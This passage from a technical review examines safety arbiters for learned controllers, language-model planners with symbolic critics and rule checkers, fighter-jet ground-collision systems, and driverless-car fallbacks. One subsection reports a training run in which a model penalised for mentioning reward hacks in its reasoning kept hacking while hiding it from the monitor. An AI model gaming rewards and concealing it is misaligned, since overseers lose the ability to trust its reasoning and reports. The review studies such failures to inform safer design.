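But the student never imitates exactly, and projection makes small errors dangerous. When the braking car is 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, projection brakes at about 2.35 m/s², the gentlest safe rate. A student that brakes at 2.3 m/s² for that second hits the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s, even with full braking afterwards. If the student's errors are equally likely in both directions, about half of its imitations of projected actions will be unsafe. An arbiter that brakes harder than necessary is a better teacher because the student also learns its safety margin.

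The training data also contain few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because the arbiter keeps the machine in the safe set. A student that makes a mistake may enter states it never met in training. Neural Simplex avoids part of this problem by simulating the policy's own unsafe proposals and penalising them. Hamilton and colleagues planned to test it from the start of training but did not include it in the 880 runs.

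### Keeping the arbiter

If the arbiter stays in place, the designer can train the policy to work well with it, and the policy does not have to be safe on its own. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Turning Safety into Competence*, using four-legged robots in a touchdown game. Two robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 m by 3 m field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

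Training had two stages. In the first, a safety filter learned to protect its robot from an opponent that tried to make it fail. In the second, the robot learned to win with this filter on, playing against current and earlier versions of its opponent. The filter then stayed on during matches.

Wu and colleagues also extend the optimality theorem to games, proving that with perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among all safe strategies. A pair of strategies is in equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own. A perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so if a player could gain by switching to another safe strategy, it could gain from the same switch in the filtered game, and the original pair would not be an equilibrium there.

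In simulated matches, the filtered robots had a higher win rate than each of eight other safe learning methods, with 3,900 games per pairing. They also had the lowest *exploitability*, which here means how often the strongest opponent in the test could beat them. A stronger opponent than those tested might beat them more often, and the learned filter was not perfect in the theorem's sense. In tests with real robots against a human player, the method also worked against tactics that were not in its training. These results support leaving the filter on, but they don't show what the robots would do without it.

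A designer who keeps the arbiter can also test the final policy and arbiter together. Kushwaha and Biron freeze the policy and the margin, then run 300 new episodes. If at most 8 are unsafe, they can state with 95% confidence that the true rate of unsafe episodes is below 5%. If the system passes, they repeat the test with smaller margins until one fails. The test needs no assumption about the arbiter's model, but its result applies only to the exact policy, arbiter and conditions tested.

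They also added the arbiter to 120 policies that had trained without it. Of these, 114 passed the test with the arbiter and 78 passed without it. A designer can therefore train a policy to be as safe as possible on its own and add the arbiter afterwards, as long as the training happens in a simulator, where crashes do no harm.

### Limits of small simulated tasks

Most of these tasks have few variables and known equations. The pendulum's state has two variables, and the drones' states have six to twelve. Hamilton and colleagues assume the policy observes the full state, and the Snake shield reads the positions of both snakes directly from the game. Such experiments can't show how a policy behaves when a camera misses an obstacle, or whether it learns to rely on an arbiter that makes the same perception error it does.

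The tests also contain too few episodes to measure rare failures. If a policy completes 1,000 independent episodes without an accident, its accident rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per episode at 95% confidence. At that rate, a drone fleet making 10,000 flights a day would have about 30 accidents a day. The tests can detect the large drops in docking, but not a policy that needs its arbiter once in 100,000 flights.

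Details of the simulator can change the conclusions. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies, they found that in some of them the proposed method had easier starting positions or more careful tuning than its competitors. After they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Kushwaha and Biron had to repeat an earlier version of their study because the benchmark had silently replaced their settings. As a result, about two thirds of the three-dimensional drone episodes would have started outside the permitted angles.

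A small change to the simulated machine can matter as much. When Kushwaha and Biron made the drone 5% heavier, the policies trained with their arbiter broke an altitude limit in every three-dimensional episode. A far more accurate model inside the arbiter did not help, because the motors could vary their thrust by only 10% and the extra weight used up half of that. With a drone 5% lighter, the same policies were unsafe in 26% of episodes on the position-holding task. Policies trained with penalties alone were never unsafe under those conditions, even though they flew without an arbiter.

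## Tests of language models paired with symbolic planners and rule checkers

The policies in those experiments issue a new command many times per second, so the arbiter has only a moment to test each one. A *language model*, a neural network trained to continue text, acts in larger steps. It can write a plan with dozens of actions, or a *tool call*, which is a request for another program to do something such as make a payment. The arbiter has time to check the plan or call before a program executes it. It can veto the proposal but seldom has a substitute ready, so it usually sends the proposal back with the reasons for the veto, and the model tries again.

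### Propose, check, return the faults, repeat

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a general design, *LLM-Modulo*, in which a language model proposes plans and separate programs, called *critics*, check them. The critics are separate because the models of the time were as bad at judging solutions as at finding them. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers to graph-colouring problems, its results got worse because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

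For formal planning problems, a critic can check a plan against a description in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which lists the preconditions and effects of each action. For example, a truck can drive from Lyon to Turin only if it is in Lyon and the problem lists a road between the two cities. After the drive, the truck is in Turin. The program VAL steps through the plan and checks that each action's preconditions hold at that step and that the final state meets the goal.

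Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the design on four scheduling tasks written in ordinary English. Their loop runs as follows:

1. A program turns the task into a prompt with instructions and worked examples.
2. The language model writes a candidate plan.
3. A format critic checks that the other critics can read the plan.
4. The other critics check the constraints, for example that a flight exists between two cities on the route.
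5. If any critic objects, a controller collects the objections and sends them to the model together with the task and the failed plan.
6. The loop ends when every critic accepts a plan, or after ten rounds.

A critic is *sound* if it accepts only plans that satisfy its constraint in the model. The loop returns a plan only after every critic has accepted it. So if the critics are sound and together cover all the constraints, every returned plan is correct relative to the model. As in Black-Box Simplex, this holds no matter how bad the proposals are.

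The argument does not imply that the loop will ever return a plan. For that, the language model has to write a valid one within ten rounds, and often it didn't:

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning (180 tasks) | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trip planning (1,600) | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
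| Meeting planning (1,000) | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling (1,000) | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

If each attempt succeeded independently at the rate of the first, GPT-4o would solve 29% of the trip-planning tasks within ten attempts. It solved 40%, which suggests that the critics' objections helped beyond giving the model extra attempts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation gives 99%, but it solved only 47%. Its failures were concentrated in tasks that it could not solve even with feedback. Of the 200 trips with ten cities, it solved 8 alone and 15 with critics, leaving 185 without a valid plan. A travel website can report that it found no plan, but a moving robot would need a backup controller, which LLM-Modulo does not include.

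Soundness matters most when the model is weak. Suppose each attempt is valid with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a critic wrongly accepts a fraction α of invalid plans. Then the share of accepted plans that are wrong is:

```
(1 − p) · α / (p + (1 − p) · α)
```

With α at 5%, this share is about 2% for a model that is right 73% of the time, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet in calendar scheduling. With the same critic, it is 58% for a model that is right 3.4% of the time, like GPT-4o in trip planning.

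Gundawar and colleagues avoided such errors by using the benchmarks' own scoring code as critics. This makes accepted plans correct almost by definition, so the scores measure how often the loop produces one, not whether the critics capture what a traveller wants.

### Newer models on the same kind of task

In early tests of formal planning, Kambhampati and colleagues found that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be executed and reached the goal. With the plan validator VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, the success rate was 82% in Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks, and 70% in a delivery problem, but only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with disguised names. They concluded that language models retrieve plans resembling ones in their training data and cannot plan by themselves.

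*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new planning problems from eight areas, some with hundreds of blocks. The models worked without tools or feedback from a critic, and the plan validator VAL checked their plans afterwards. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, which solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

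When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight areas from their structure, so memory may have helped there. But in the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems than it had with the original names.

The two kinds of planner do well on different problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about preparing sandwiches for children, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the 45 problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. A system that ran both and kept any plan VAL accepted would have solved at least 279 of the 360 problems, the sum of the better score in each area. Such a system would use a lot of energy, because the language model uses orders of magnitude more than a planner on a single processor core.

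A symbolic component may add little to a language model's score on easier problems. *PlanBench*, a widely used set of planning tasks, has Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares language models using PDDL with the same models alone. GPT-5-mini solved 91.6% with PDDL and 76.6% without, while Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% either way. GPT-5.4 gained a lot with PDDL, reaching 100% on three of the four tasks.

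Anyone who wants to execute Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans still needs the validator to identify which ones are wrong, because the model failed on 115 of Corrêa and colleagues' problems.

### Rules for agents that act

Most of what people ask of an *agent*, a program in which a language model chooses tool calls until a task is done, has no PDDL description. Designers can instead check each action against rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for this. A rule names an event, a condition and a response:

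```
trigger   Transfer
check     not is_to_family_member
enforce   user_inspection
```

Before the agent transfers money, the software evaluates the *predicate* `is_to_family_member`, a short program that returns true or false. If the recipient is not a relative, the user has to approve the payment. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or make the language model reconsider. Evaluating the predicates takes one to three milliseconds.

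*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts from whole policy documents, such as a company handbook. GPT-4o splits the text into individual policies, notes the scope and definitions of each, and translates them into temporal logic, the notation used for the water tank's safety rule. It then breaks up vague rules, merges duplicates and groups the rules by the action they concern. Human experts can correct the result. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for it and determines which predicates are true, for example by searching the history or asking a smaller model a yes-or-no question. A program then checks each rule formally.

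The last step is a weighing of rules, because Chen and colleagues expect some extracted rules to be inaccurate, and enforcing all of them absolutely would cause many false alarms. Each rule *r* has a learned weight θ_r, and the action passes if acting is sufficiently more probable than not acting:

```
P(choice) ∝ exp( sum of θ_r over the rules that the choice satisfies )

allow the action if   P(act) − P(not act) ≥ ε
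```

Suppose acting breaks a rule of weight 1, and not acting breaks a different rule of weight 2. With ε at zero, the agent may act and break the first rule. Like the probabilistic logic shields of Yang and colleagues, this approach reduces violations but does not prevent all of them.

The measured errors of both systems are as follows:

| Checker and test | Missed violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
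| AgentSpec, hand-written rules, risky code | 31 of 364 programs not flagged | 58 of 333 flagged programs harmless |
| AgentSpec, hand-written rules, household robot | none | safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| AgentSpec, rules written by OpenAI's o1, household robot | 29% of dangerous cases | 4% of blocked cases |
| ShieldAgent, recorded web tasks | 10% of broken rules not identified | 4.8% of safe cases |

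The rows are hard to compare because each rate has a different denominator. The first row leaves out two types of request for which the agent never wrote the requested flaw. Most of the unflagged programs belonged to a single category, and about one alarm in six was false. Without rules, the robot in the household test carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, but it carried out none with them. People wrote those rules knowing the benchmark's risk categories, so the rules could be more likely to miss new dangers.

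The figures for o1's rules are uncertain. Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, and the numbers in the table are based on these. But elsewhere they describe the 95.56% as the share of risky cases blocked, which would mean the rules missed only about 4% of them.

ShieldAgent did much better on recorded tasks than GPT-4o did with the whole policy in its prompt. GPT-4o identified only 31.5% of the broken rules. ShieldAgent took about half a minute per case, which is too slow for a car but acceptable for many office tasks.

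Its results were weaker when it gave a working agent feedback on each step of tasks on six websites. The share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 45% to 64% on average, and from 22.8% to 50.7% on the software platform GitLab. The results may have been weaker because each task has many steps, and missing one violation is enough to make the whole task noncompliant. The agent may also have failed to act on the feedback.

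### Errors between text and symbols

Most of the errors that Wang and colleagues describe in o1's rules arose before any rule ran. The software followed the rules as written, but the rules or their predicates did not match what people meant.

Some translations were too broad. o1 turned the guideline not to pour liquids where this is unsafe into a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Others were too narrow. A rule about where to put down a lit candle did not check whether the robot was holding one. Another, meant to keep unsuitable objects off a hot stove, allowed a kettle full of wine. o1 also applied the 30 km/h limit for driving in rain or fog only to the fast lane. Its driving rules prevented five of eight violations, while the hand-written ones prevented all eight.

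A gap in a rule can cause a false alarm or a miss, depending on what the rule lists. The hand-written rule for pouring lists objects that may get wet, so the robot cannot pour water onto anything mistakenly left off the list. One of o1's rules listed configuration files that the agent must not delete, so it did not protect files missing from the list. Listing what is permitted is safer where a miss is worse than a false alarm.

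A correct rule can still give the wrong result if the facts it uses are wrong. In Wang and colleagues' payment example, a user regularly sends money to a son called Bob and may later have a colleague with the same name. If `is_to_family_member` compares names and not account numbers, it returns true for both, and the system pays the colleague without asking the user. The chance that at least one fact is wrong rises with the number of facts a rule needs. If a model judges each of five predicates correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time.

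LLM-Modulo can also miss translation errors. Its critics need the plan in their own notation, and Kambhampati and colleagues use a language model to translate it. They propose another critic to check the syntax, but it would miss a well-formed translation with the wrong meaning. Gundawar and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo write the critics, which matched the benchmark's own after small corrections. They could confirm the match because the benchmark already had correct critics, which a new task would lack.

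A symbolic checker is poorly suited to detecting these mistakes. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of actions and objects with random strings, the classical planners were unaffected, because they do not use the meanings of names. For the same reason, VAL cannot detect that a condition called "safe to pour" leaves out laptops. A language model might detect the omission, but the check would then again depend on a component without guarantees.

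These tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and o1. Newer models probably make fewer translation errors, given that models have become better at planning since GPT-4, though this is only indirect evidence about translation.

### Training a model against its checker

The language model stayed the same in all these tests. Kambhampati and colleagues also suggest training models on the plans that critics have accepted, which works if the critics check everything that matters. In Gundawar and colleagues' meeting task, the goal is to meet as many friends as possible, but the critic checks only the format and whether each meeting is feasible, so a plan to meet one friend can pass. Training a model only to pass this check would not reward it for attempting a harder schedule.

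*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an effect of this kind that Google observed in a real training run. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search that text for signs of a *reward hack*, a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them.

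Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions track the true number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that hacking was declining.

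In a second run, the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty on the text is therefore probably why the model was silent about hacks in the first run. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The model could avoid part of this penalty by writing a different explanation for the same action. In control tasks, penalties for triggering an arbiter often made policies safer. Those arbiters tested the action itself, so a policy could avoid the penalty only by proposing a different action.

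The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. The count of unmentioned hacks depends on how well Google could recognise a hack from the solution alone, and all of these figures would omit any hacks that left no trace in either the reasoning or the solution.

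## Flight records, road deployments and an accident investigation

Since late 2014, US Air Force F-16 fighters have flown with an arbiter called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It applies the Simplex principle with the human pilot, rather than a learned policy, as the controller that nobody can verify. If the system calculates that the jet is about to hit the ground, it takes control, flies one fixed escape manoeuvre and hands control back.

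The system is designed to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

### When the jet takes over

Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes the sequence:

1. The computer predicts the jet's path from its GPS position and altitude.
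2. It compares the path with a digital terrain map stored on board.
3. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to evade.
4. If the pilot does not act, it rolls the jet upright and starts a 5 g climb.
5. Once the jet is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system waits until the last moment to start the manoeuvre, and the pilot can override it. The company developed the system with the Air Force and NASA.

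How late the system can wait depends on how much height the manoeuvre needs. Suppose the jet is already upright, dives at an angle γ with a constant speed *v*, and pulls *n* g from the first instant. The equations of motion then give:

```
height lost = (v²/g) · ln( (n − cos γ) / (n − 1) )
```

In a 45° dive at 250 m/s, a jet loses about 450 m of altitude during a 5 g recovery. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 177 m, so the system has to act at about 630 m above the ground. The real system also allows for the jet's performance and the shape of the ground.

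An upright pilot who pulls 8 g needs only about 260 m to recover. At 350 m, a capable pilot could still pull out but the automatic manoeuvre could not, so the arbiter has to act before the jet gets that low, even if the pilot has the dive under control. The arbiter has to intervene earlier when the backup is weaker, as with the car whose backup braked too gently.

The Air Force dealt with unwanted interventions by ranking its requirements. Shapiro gives them in order of priority:

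- **Do no harm.** The system must not lose control of the jet, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
- **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without interruption.
- **Prevent collisions.**

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues reverse the Air Force's ranking, putting the safety rule first and minimal interference second. Under the Air Force's ranking, the system may allow some avoidable crashes if preventing them would interrupt normal flying. That compromise is reasonable for an arbiter with an override, because pilots would probably stop trusting one that kept interrupting them.

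Before the system entered service, the Air Force Research Laboratory tested it on 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries, none of which failed. If the recoveries were independent, the true failure rate was below about 0.18% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't include cases where the system should have begun a recovery but didn't.

### Twelve aircraft and thirteen pilots

The highest published count of saves is 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, gave these numbers as a minimum at a conference, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026). The count may be some years old, because Lockheed Martin gives the same one on a web page where 2019 and 2020 are still in the future. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*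 lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

None of these sources lists jets that hit the ground despite having Auto GCAS. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain, but successes alone can't confirm that estimate. Auto GCAS also can't save a jet that can no longer fly properly. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) reports one such loss, of an F-16C that crashed in a field after partially losing power.

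Counting an event as a save also requires a judgement made afterwards. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and the jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet within seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, saw it roll upright and climb, but could not tell whether the system or the student had recovered it. The answer came later from the recording of the head-up display. The evidence for a save is strong here because an unconscious pilot would not have pulled out in time. It would be weaker for a pilot who was awake but distracted, and who might have looked up a second later.

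According to Shapiro, the Air Force halted the programme in the 1990s on the basis of accident figures. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that those figures did not account for flying hours. When he added them, it became clear that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated. The count of saves also needs to be adjusted for flying hours. A stronger test would compare ground collisions per flying hour in equipped and unequipped jets on similar missions.

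Based on past accident rates, the Air Force forecast that the system would save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. The number of lives saved has already passed the forecast, and the number of aircraft saved is approaching it. This is good evidence that the system is effective, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

These numbers are also weak evidence of how a learned policy would behave under the same arbiter. Pilots avoid the ground for their own safety, and nobody trains them by rewarding them for reaching a target as fast as possible with Auto GCAS on. A policy trained that way could learn to rely on the 5 g recovery to pull out of dives.

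The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the Israeli Air Force will soon fit it to its F-16s. The US Navy will begin installing it on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week.

### Standards for runtime assurance in aircraft

Aircraft software has to pass certification, and current verification methods cannot certify highly complex autonomous software. Runtime assurance reduces the task to certifying the monitor and the backup controller. ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes a standard practice for this approach, F3269. The first version, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 version covers aircraft in general.

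An aircraft has several layers of control, from mission planning down to the control surfaces, and an error in one layer can invalidate the safety argument for another. Engineers can handle this with *assume-guarantee contracts*. For example, the flight management layer assumes that the layers below it stay within their limits and that its own inputs are valid. If these assumptions hold, it guarantees that the aircraft follows its path and keeps a safe position. The monitor checks these conditions in flight. Such contracts are easier to write for the lower layers, where the laws of motion define what counts as a failure, than for a mission planner that decides which town to survey first.

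### Learned agents in a fighter jet

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force uses to test flight software. In December 2022, learned agents from four developers flew it in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions some differences from the simulated results but no major problems.

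The agents had learned to dogfight in billions of simulated runs, and they consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The agents could therefore use manoeuvres that might have broken a real jet. The team added structural limits before the live flights. Defense News mentions other rules the agents had not yet learned to follow, such as those for combat training.

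In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks. It began with defensive flying and moved on to attacks and nose-to-nose passes. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed a jet covers 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot has very little time to react.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor its systems and switch between agents. They could disengage the AI at any time, but according to Defense News they never had to take over. The Air Force and DARPA did not disclose how often the agents won, and the programme manager cited classification. Published accounts also omit how often the structural limits changed an agent's command, so it is unclear whether the agents had learned to respect the limits or relied on something else to enforce them.

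Defense News counts 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights. Even if every flight had been an independent trial of the same system, 21 flights without a takeover would be compatible with a takeover rate of up to 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. But the system kept changing. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. The tests demonstrated that a team can fly learned agents in a real fighter under supervision, but there were far too few flights to establish a failure rate.

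In February 2026, AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* relayed a report that test pilots had used AI aboard the X-62A to evade a simulated missile. Uncrewed jets have also flown with similar software. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* describes a 2025 flight in which an MQ-20 drone switched between two companies' AI pilots in the air.

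### SafetyNet on the streets of San Francisco

For cars, the most detailed public test of a learned planner with a rule-based fallback is still an early one. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, trained a neural network on 300 hours of human driving. The network receives the positions of nearby road users, the map, the traffic lights and the route, and it proposes a trajectory for the next few seconds. A rule-based layer then checks three things:

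- **Feasibility.** Acceleration, steering and changes in both must stay within the car's limits.
- **Legality.** The car must not run a red light or stop sign, violate right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- **Collision risk.** The trajectory must keep clear of the predicted positions of other road users.

If the proposal passes, the car executes it unchanged. Otherwise the layer generates trajectories along the lane that keep the current speed, keep a distance from the car ahead or make an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and executes the one closest to the network's proposal:

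```
executed = the safe candidate τ that minimises ‖τ_proposed − τ‖
```

This is projection onto a short list of candidates. It avoids the averaging problem, because the car never drives a mixture of two plans. Vitelli and colleagues compared the network with and without the layer in simulations based on 80 hours of recorded driving:

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | With fallback layer |
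|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving too passively | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Collisions fell by 95%. The layer kept collisions low even with networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving, which crashed much more often on their own. Much of the benefit came from correcting simple geometric errors. The network cut corners too closely and treated large vehicles as car-sized.

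Vitelli and colleagues describe the layer as providing safety guarantees, but it still had 4.6 collisions per 1,000 simulated miles, or about one every 217 miles. Although the simulation counted any approach within 5 cm as a collision, this rate rules out a guarantee in the sense of the shield or Simplex proofs. In one failure, the network had moved the car close to the lane boundary just as an oncoming car suddenly changed speed. The layer did not limit how close the car could get to the boundary, and it did not fully allow for errors in predicting other drivers. By the time it intervened, none of its trajectories left a comfortable gap. An invariant safe set is meant to exclude such states, but computing one for city traffic requires a bound on what other drivers may do.

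The researchers also drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with human safety drivers. The fallback was in control for 7.9% of the driving time. The layer rejects proposals for discomfort and traffic violations as well as collision risk, so this figure doesn't measure how often the network would have crashed. The test was too short to check the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, because a car with that rate would have about a 50% chance of driving 150 miles without a collision.

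The network learned by imitating people, without the fallback layer running, so it could not learn to exploit the layer. If engineers later improved it by reinforcement learning with the layer switched on, they would need the removal tests used for trained agents. Running the rule-based planner alone would also have helped measure how much the learned planner contributed.

### How production cars settle disagreements

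In early 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained how the Mercedes-Benz CLA chooses between its learned stack and its classical safety stack. If the system is "not very confident" in a situation, the "policy and safety evaluator" hands over to "a simpler, safer guardrail system", TechInformed reported.

The switching here depends on confidence, so it fails if the learned stack is confidently wrong. The CLA's driver is a further safeguard. The head of Mercedes-Benz called the software "a very sophisticated level two system", according to Constellation Research. At level 2, the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible.

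Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, uses a form of voting. If three sensors each produce a decision on whether to brake, the car can follow the majority. It doesn't brake on any single sensor's signal because that would triple the amount of unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*. But three systems may propose three different paths, leaving no majority, so Mobileye gives them different roles. The Primary proposes a path, the Guardian checks whether that path is valid, and the car follows the Fallback's path if the Guardian rejects the Primary's.

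Suppose each of the three is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The car then follows a wrong path in three cases:

```
Guardian accepts a wrong path                              ε²
Guardian rejects a wrong path, and Fallback is wrong too   ε² · (1 − ε)
Guardian rejects a correct path, and Fallback is wrong     ε² · (1 − ε)

total                                                      3ε² − 2ε³
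```

This equals the error rate of a majority vote among three and agrees with a theorem in Mobileye's slides that the error is of order ε². If each part fails once in 1,000 decisions, the combination fails about three times in a million.

The result depends heavily on the parts failing independently. If 1% of each part's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail together, such as a misleading road marking, that adds ten failures per million, more than three times as many as all the independent failures combined.

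The BMW Personal Pilot L3 also uses a vote. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the car's main channel plans for comfort and considers safety constraints based on all sensors together. Separate channels compute safety constraints from individual sensors. If the car violates two or more of these constraints, it switches to a safe fallback trajectory. Requiring two violations reduces emergency stops for objects that only one sensor has falsely detected.

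Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a veto. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories produced by the company's generative model. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer checks every trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". But the layer is itself AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Although the constraints may be explicit rules, the complete checker is not a symbolic component that engineers can analyse exhaustively.

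Waymo calls the layer independent, but its 2025 description makes this less certain because the model that generates trajectories also generates "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, an object the model misses could be missing from both the plan and the check. Waymo has not published enough about the design to determine how much the layer and the model share.

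Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that end-to-end systems alone cannot meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building such systems, and notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour its own head start. Waymo's best evidence is the driving record it reported in December 2025, with more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers after well over 100 million driverless miles. That result reflects the entire system, including its sensors, maps and choice of roads. Neither Waymo nor NVIDIA gives an intervention rate in these statements, so their arbiters' contribution is unknown.

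### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

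| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the system classified her | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | vehicle, not in the car's path | none |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | unknown object, not moving | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | alternately vehicle and unknown object | none |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | bicycle, not moving | none |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | unknown object, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer around her |
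| 1.2 | 43 mph | bicycle, in the car's path | emergency; system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | bicycle, in the car's path | alarm; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | no new classification | operator starts to steer |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, which showed that she was moving across the road.

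Uber had also built a delay into emergency braking. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added the delay because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently. The operator received no warning during that second. Afterwards, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

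The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it after about 21 m if the full force had been available at once. But under Uber's limit on how fast braking could increase, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, so removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little.

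The earlier errors mattered more. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m away and could have stopped in time with ordinary braking of about 2.7 m/s², well below the emergency threshold. By the time the perception system gave the arbiter a correct warning, it had almost no useful options left.

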